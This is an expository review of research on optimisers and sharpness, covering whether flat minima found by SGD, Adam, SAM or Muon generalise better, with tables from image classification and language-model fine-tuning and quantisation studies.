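Adam also did better on the hardest groups in four standard benchmarks, two of images and two of text. Simple features can still work better than richer ones when the test data resemble the training data, so Vasudeva and colleagues do not conclude that richer features are always preferable. SGD's advantage on ordinary image tests is therefore compatible with Adam's advantage when a simple cue is misleading.

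### The sharpness comparisons side by side

In most of these experiments, SGD finds flatter solutions than plain Adam when flatness is measured by raw curvature. The difference shrinks or reverses under measures that adjust for the scale of the weights or the concentration of curvature. The flatter solution is often not the more accurate one.

| Study | Measure | Flatter | Better on held-out data |
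|---|---|---|---|
| Čović and colleagues, CIFAR-10, fixed rate | largest eigenvalue | SGD | Adam |
| Same runs | adaptive sharpness | no clear difference | Adam |
| Čović and colleagues, CIFAR-10, falling rate | largest eigenvalue and adaptive sharpness | SGD | equal |
| Ahmed and colleagues, MNIST | trace and Fisher sharpness | Adam | nearly equal |
| Ahmed and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | trace | SGD | SGD, slightly |
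| Same runs | Fisher sharpness | Adam | SGD, slightly |
| *Dynamic Momentum Recalibration*, CIFAR-100 | largest eigenvalues and trace | AdamW | SGD |
| Li and colleagues, matrix factorisation | trace | SGD | SGD |
| Same runs | sum of square roots of the Hessian's diagonal | Adam | SGD |

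## Does a flat minimum generalise better?

Whether Adam prefers flat minima matters in practice mainly if flatness affects how well a network does on new data. Three claims about this are easy to confuse. The first is that among solutions with similar training loss, the flatter ones have lower test error. The second is that changing training so that it ends somewhere flatter lowers test error. The third and strongest is that a given optimiser does well because it finds flat minima. The first claim is a correlation and can hold without the other two, for instance if a high learning rate makes solutions flatter and separately makes them more accurate.

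### Fewer bits for a flat minimum

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), whom Heusel and colleagues cite, described a flat minimum as a large connected region of parameter settings with nearly constant error. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) summarises the argument that flat minima generalise better because they can be described with less precision than sharp ones, and statistical models with shorter descriptions generalise better.

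Suppose that rounding one parameter may raise the loss by at most δ. If the curvature is S, the rounding error r must satisfy ½Sr² ≤ δ, so it can be as large as √(2δ/S). A parameter that lies somewhere in a range of width R then takes about

log₂(R/r) = log₂R + ½ log₂S − ½ log₂(2δ)

bits to write down. Each fourfold increase in curvature costs one more bit per parameter.

Short descriptions help because there are few of them. At most 2ᵏ networks have a description of k bits, and with fewer candidates, it is less likely that any of them fits n training examples by luck. If we fix the code before seeing the data, a standard bound limits the gap between training and test error to roughly √(k ln 2/(2n)). With 50,000 training images, guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 percentage points requires a description of no more than about 1,400 bits, far less than one bit per parameter in a modern network.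 The argument gives a reason to prefer flat minima, but the bound guarantees little about large networks.

The number of bits also depends on the range R. If we measure a parameter in units ten times smaller, R and r both grow tenfold and the number of bits stays the same. The argument is therefore a reason to prefer a minimum that is flat relative to the size of the weights, even if its raw curvature is not low.

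### Sharp minima from large batches

Keskar and colleagues ran the best-known experiments. They trained six networks with Adam until the loss stopped improving, comparing batches of 256 examples with batches of a tenth of the training data. To measure sharpness, they let each weight θⱼ move by up to 0.001(|θⱼ| + 1) and recorded the largest rise in the loss they could find, as a percentage of one plus the loss. The table gives averages over five runs. TIMIT is a collection of recorded speech.

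| Network | Test accuracy, small batches | Test accuracy, large batches | Sharpness, small batches | Sharpness, large batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| TIMIT, fully connected | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| CIFAR-10, shallow convolutional | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| CIFAR-10, deep convolutional | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| CIFAR-100, shallow convolutional | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
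| CIFAR-100, deep convolutional | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

In all six cases, large batches led to a much sharper minimum and a lower test accuracy. Every run used Adam, so the experiment also shows that gradient noise can strongly affect where Adam ends up. However, a larger increase in sharpness did not always come with a larger loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, large batches raised the deep network's sharpness by a factor of 107 and the shallow network's by a factor of 25, but the deep network lost less accuracy.

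Keskar and colleagues also tried several remedies, including data augmentation and adversarial training. These narrowed the accuracy gap but still led to relatively sharp minima, so sharpness probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

One possible cause of the generalisation gap between small and large batches is the number of updates. With 50,000 images, a pass through the data takes 195 updates at a batch size of 256 but only 10 at a batch size of 5,000. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017), a reply to Keskar and colleagues, examines whether the length of training explains the gap. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), adapting the number of updates can eliminate it. The survey also describes ImageNet training with batches of up to 8,192 images and no loss of accuracy, which required a learning rate proportional to the batch size and a gradual warm-up.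 These results show that the batch-size experiments changed more than sharpness. They don't show that sharpness is harmless, because longer training and higher learning rates may also flatten the solution.

### Rescaling a ReLU network

The main theoretical objection comes from Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. It applies to networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The simplest two-layer example has one weight in each layer:

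f(x) = θ₂ max(0, θ₁x)

Since max(0, 10z) equals 10 max(0, z), we can multiply θ₁ by 10 and divide θ₂ by 10 without changing f(x) for any x. The Hessian does change. Its first-layer entries shrink by a factor of 100, its second-layer entries grow by a factor of 100, and the entries that link the layers stay the same. If the network has to return 1 for the input 1, with the same squared loss as in the earlier two-weight example, the numbers are:

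| Weights (θ₁, θ₂) | H₁₁ | H₁₂ | H₂₂ | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (10, 0.1) | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 100.01 |

Both networks give the same output for every input, so they generalise equally well, even though one is 50 times as sharp as the other. The earlier example with a = 3a′ changed only the units, whereas here the units stay fixed and the weights move to another point on the curve of perfect fits.

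Larger factors make the sharpness as high as we like, and in deeper networks the same trick can raise many of the Hessian's eigenvalues at once. Measuring flatness by the volume of the low-loss region, as Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's description suggests, does not help. Dinh and colleagues prove that this volume is infinite for every non-trivial minimum of such a network, because the region extends forever along the curve. By this measure, all these minima are equally flat. Keskar and colleagues' measure also fails when applied to all weights, because the added 1 in |θⱼ| + 1 does not scale with the weight.

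The objection rules out any general law that low raw sharpness causes good generalisation, but the two may still be correlated among the minima that training reaches, since training may never go near (10, 0.1). In the network with two weights, for example, gradient flow keeps θ₁² − θ₂² constant, so layers that start balanced stay balanced.

### Scale-invariant measures and test error

The usual reply is to measure sharpness relative to the size of the weights, as the argument about bits already suggested. Adaptive sharpness, which Čović and colleagues used, does this. If each weight moves at random by about a small fraction ρ of its size, the average rise in the loss at a minimum is

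½ρ² Σⱼ Hⱼⱼθⱼ²

The sum is 1 + 1 = 2 at (1, 1) and 0.01 × 100 + 100 × 0.01 = 2 at (10, 0.1).

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts test error. In classifiers, multiplying the last layer by a constant greater than 1 still changes this sharpness, even though it only makes the network more confident and doesn't change which class it picks. The paper therefore also tested a version that first rescales the network's outputs to a standard size.

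They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of model pairs in which the sharper model has the higher test error, minus the share in which it has the lower test error. If flat solutions generalise better, the correlation should be clearly positive. The vision transformers in the table are image classifiers with a transformer architecture, CLIP is a model pretrained on images with captions, and BERT is an older language model.

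| Models | Number | Correlation of sharpness with test error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 200 | 0.30 and −0.36 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 200 | −0.68 without output rescaling |
| Vision transformers, ImageNet | 56 | near zero or negative |
| CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, tested on altered images | 72 | negative |
| BERT fine-tuned on a language inference task | 50 | at most 0.04 |

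A correlation of −0.68 means that the flatter of two models had the higher test error in about 84 per cent of pairs. The BERT models are particularly useful because they differed only in their random seeds. Their error on one set of unusual sentences ranged from 45 to 95 per cent, and sharpness hardly predicted it.

The CIFAR-10 results include only models with a training error of at most 1 per cent, so incomplete training does not explain the weak correlations. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness correlated strongly with test error among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, but not when they compared models with different augmentation. They also tested a weaker hypothesis, that the flattest models generalise well even if some sharp ones do too, and found no consistent support for it.

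Their most plausible explanation is that sharpness mainly tracks the learning rate. On CIFAR-10, higher learning rates gave flatter solutions, as the stability account predicts. A high learning rate often helps a ResNet trained from scratch, but in fine-tuning it can destroy useful features that CLIP learned from a much larger dataset, so the flatter models do worse on altered images. Flatness can therefore correlate positively with generalisation in one setting and negatively in another, even though higher learning rates give flatter solutions in both.

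Even an invariant measure has to suit the task. For a regression model with weights wⱼ = uⱼvⱼ, Andriushchenko and colleagues show that, with a suitable scaling, average adaptive sharpness is Σⱼ|wⱼ| and worst-case adaptive sharpness is the largest |wⱼ|. The worst-case version is lower for (½, ½) than for (1, 0), so it favours the less sparse solution, which is the wrong choice if the true vector is sparse. In 200 such models trained with a sparse true vector, the average version reached a correlation of about 0.8. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025), which proposes another invariant measure, also notes that measures with the same invariance can differ in how well they track generalisation.

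### Lowering sharpness on purpose

Correlations cannot show what happens when we make a solution flatter, but sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) comes closer to a direct test. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, replace the loss at θ by the largest loss within a distance ρ of θ. Finding that largest loss exactly would be too expensive, so each update approximates it in two steps:

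1. Compute the gradient g at θ and move uphill to θ̂ = θ + ρg/|g|.
2. Compute the gradient at θ̂, return to θ, and step from there: new θ = θ − η∇L(θ̂).

Each SAM update needs two gradients instead of one, which roughly doubles the computation. Any optimiser can use the second gradient, so SAM also works with AdamW.

Away from a minimum, the loss at θ̂ is approximately L + ρ|∇L|, so SAM penalises steep slopes, much as momentum does. Close to a minimum, an uphill step in the sharpest direction raises the loss by about ½ρ²S. In the network with two weights, minimising this higher loss moves the parameters along the curve ab = 1. When the fit is nearly exact and η is small, each update shrinks a² − b² by a fraction of about 2ηρ², so the weights approach the network's flattest solution, (1, 1). With η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05, a² − b² halves in about 14,000 steps.

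Foret and colleagues compared SAM with SGD on heavily tuned image classifiers. They allowed SGD twice as many passes through the data and reported its better result. The table gives test errors in per cent, averaged over five runs. AutoAugment is an elaborate form of data augmentation.

| Network and augmentation | CIFAR-10, SGD | CIFAR-10, SAM | CIFAR-100, SGD | CIFAR-100, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
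| WideResNet, 200 epochs, basic | 3.5 | 2.7 | 18.8 | 16.5 |
| WideResNet, 1,800 epochs, AutoAugment | 2.2 | 1.6 | 16.1 | 12.8 |
| Shake-Shake, AutoAugment | 1.9 | 1.6 | 14.1 | 12.8 |
| PyramidNet, basic | 4.0 | 2.7 | 19.7 | 14.6 |

This is the best evidence that an intervention aimed at flatness improves generalisation. The gains are far larger than the variation between runs, and extra training time does not explain them.

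It is less clear whether flatness is the reason. Foret and colleagues motivate SAM with an upper bound on the test loss. The bound is the largest training loss within distance ρ of the weights θ, plus a term that grows with |θ|²/ρ². Moving the weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) raises |θ|² from 2 to about 100, which loosens the bound without changing the network's predictions. The bound also doesn't explain why SAM works better when each processor computes its own uphill step from its share of the batch, because it concerns the loss on the whole training set.

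In *Minor First, Major Last*, Moon, Si and Yun (2026) found that SAM can change which features a network uses. They studied a classifier with weights wⱼ = uⱼvⱼ and, in the simplest case, a single positive example with features (1, 2). Gradient descent comes to rely on the stronger feature. SAM may rely on the weaker one first and shift to the stronger one later, which Moon and colleagues attribute to the division by |g| in the uphill step. A variant that moves every weight by ρ can permanently stop using the stronger feature. If ρ = 1, and u and v both start at 1.2 for the weaker feature and 0.8 for the stronger one, the weight on the stronger feature shrinks to zero while the other grows. The loss in this problem keeps falling as the weights grow, so there is no finite minimum whose flatness could explain which feature SAM relies on. SAM's success on images could likewise come partly from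 the features it learns.

Attributing an ordinary optimiser's success to flatness requires still more evidence. An experimenter would have to show that the optimiser finds flatter solutions than its rival, and that its advantage disappears when both reach equally flat solutions. The comparisons of Adam and SGD have not done this.

### Forgetting and quantisation in language models

Overfitting is a smaller problem in language-model pretraining. When a model sees each text only once, every batch is new to it until the moment it trains on it, so training loss and test loss stay close together. Flatness can hardly reduce a gap that barely exists. It may still matter for what happens later, because developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model on other data and often compress it. Both change the weights. If they change by Δ, the pretraining loss rises by about

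½ΔᵀHΔ

near a minimum, which is half the squared length of the change times the curvature in its direction.

In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether flatter models forget less during fine-tuning. They pretrained models of 20 to 150 million parameters with AdamW, with and without SAM, and fine-tuned them on five datasets. For a 60-million-parameter model pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on computer code raised the pretraining loss by 0.5 without SAM and by 0.1 with it, at the same fine-tuning loss. SAM's advantage grew with the amount of pretraining data. It held even between models with equal pretraining loss, so SAM does not help merely by slowing training.

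Quantising the models, by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, also raised the loss less for those trained with SAM. After pretraining on 24 billion tokens, the increase was 0.08 with SAM and 0.14 without it.

The largest test used OLMo-2-1B, an openly published model with about a billion parameters, pretrained on 4 trillion tokens. Watts and colleagues trained it on another 50 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate, using either the standard recipe or SAM. Before any fine-tuning, the SAM version scored slightly lower on a set of benchmarks, at 42.9 against 43.2. It lost less of that performance afterwards, as the next table shows.

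| Later change to the 1-billion-parameter model | Reduction in benchmark loss with SAM |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on MetaMath (mathematics) | 31% |
| Fine-tuning on StackMathQA (mathematics) | 22% |
| Fine-tuning on Tülu-3 (following instructions) | 35% |
| Fine-tuning on MusicPile (music) | no improvement |
| 4-bit quantisation | 40% |

The MusicPile entry is based on the paper's conclusion, although an earlier passage describes the SAM model as more robust on all four datasets. MusicPile showed some of the largest gains in the smaller models, so the failure is hard to explain by the type of data alone.

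To check the mechanism, Watts and colleagues measured curvature along the fine-tuning direction in the 60-million-parameter models. Both SAM and a higher peak learning rate lowered it, and the higher learning rate also reduced forgetting. This supports flatness as the explanation more directly than SAM's image results do, because the quadratic formula relates curvature to the damage. But the formula usually overestimated the damage, and it became less accurate with more pretraining data, where SAM helped most. Curvature therefore seems more reliable for predicting which model forgets less than for predicting how much a model forgets.

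Smaller gains come from Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms*, who in October added SAM-like steps to Muon. Their main method, SOMA, saves computation by reusing the previous step's gradient for the uphill move. They continued training two small published models for about 1,500 steps and then quantised them to 4 bits. For Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, the increases in perplexity were:

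| Base optimiser | No uphill step | Reused gradient | Fresh gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 10.96% | 10.55% | 10.20% |
| AdamW | 11.12% | not tested | 10.46% |
| SGD | 14.46% | not tested | 14.56% |

On nanoGPT, all the Muon variants had almost the same perplexity after quantisation, between 23.85 and 23.87. Geetika and colleagues also report that SOMA reduced forgetting only slightly. Their intervention was much shorter than Watts and colleagues' and started from finished models, which may be why it had so little effect. The choice of base optimiser mattered more than the uphill step.

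### AdamW and Muon after fine-tuning

Muon usually reaches a lower pretraining loss than AdamW, but this advantage may not last through fine-tuning. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, November 2026) covers nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs, with models of 30 to 600 million parameters, and compares how well each model learned a new task and how much pretraining knowledge it kept. Muon's models did better when there was little pretraining data, and AdamW's did better when there was a lot. The switch came earlier in larger models. On StackMathQA, it came at 320 pretraining tokens per parameter for the smallest model and at 10 for the largest.

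Li, Gai and colleagues explained this result using the margin-to-spread ratio rather than Hessian sharpness, although it looks like another case of a flatter model forgetting less. A model gives a score to every possible next token, and the ratio is the correct token's score minus the average score of the wrong ones, divided by the standard deviation of the wrong scores. If the correct token scores 10 and the wrong ones average 2 with a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is 4. A higher ratio makes it harder for small changes in the scores to lift a wrong token above the correct one. Muon had the higher ratio with little data and AdamW had the higher ratio with a lot, in line with the results after fine-tuning.

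They did, however, measure something close to flatness. They added random noise to each weight matrix, in proportion to the matrix's size, and recorded how much the loss rose. For small noise of relative size δ, the expected rise is approximately

½δ² Σ_W |W|² tr(H_W)/n_W

where |W| is the size of matrix W, n_W its number of entries and H_W its part of the Hessian. This is an average-case sharpness that does not change when we multiply one layer by 10 and divide the next by 10.

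By this measure, AdamW's models were flatter than Muon's at every amount of data tested, and the difference grew with more data. This matches the ranking that Čović and colleagues found in image classifiers trained with a falling learning rate. Flatness limits how much performance a model loses in fine-tuning, but with little data, Muon's models still did better afterwards because they started from a lower loss.

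The noise test and the margin-to-spread ratio agree fairly well across the 72 models Li, Gai and colleagues tested, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But when data is scarce, Muon has the better ratio while AdamW has the smaller rise in loss in the noise test. The theory does not show which measure matters more for AdamW, because it compares Muon with plain gradient descent and the proof covers only the first step of training.
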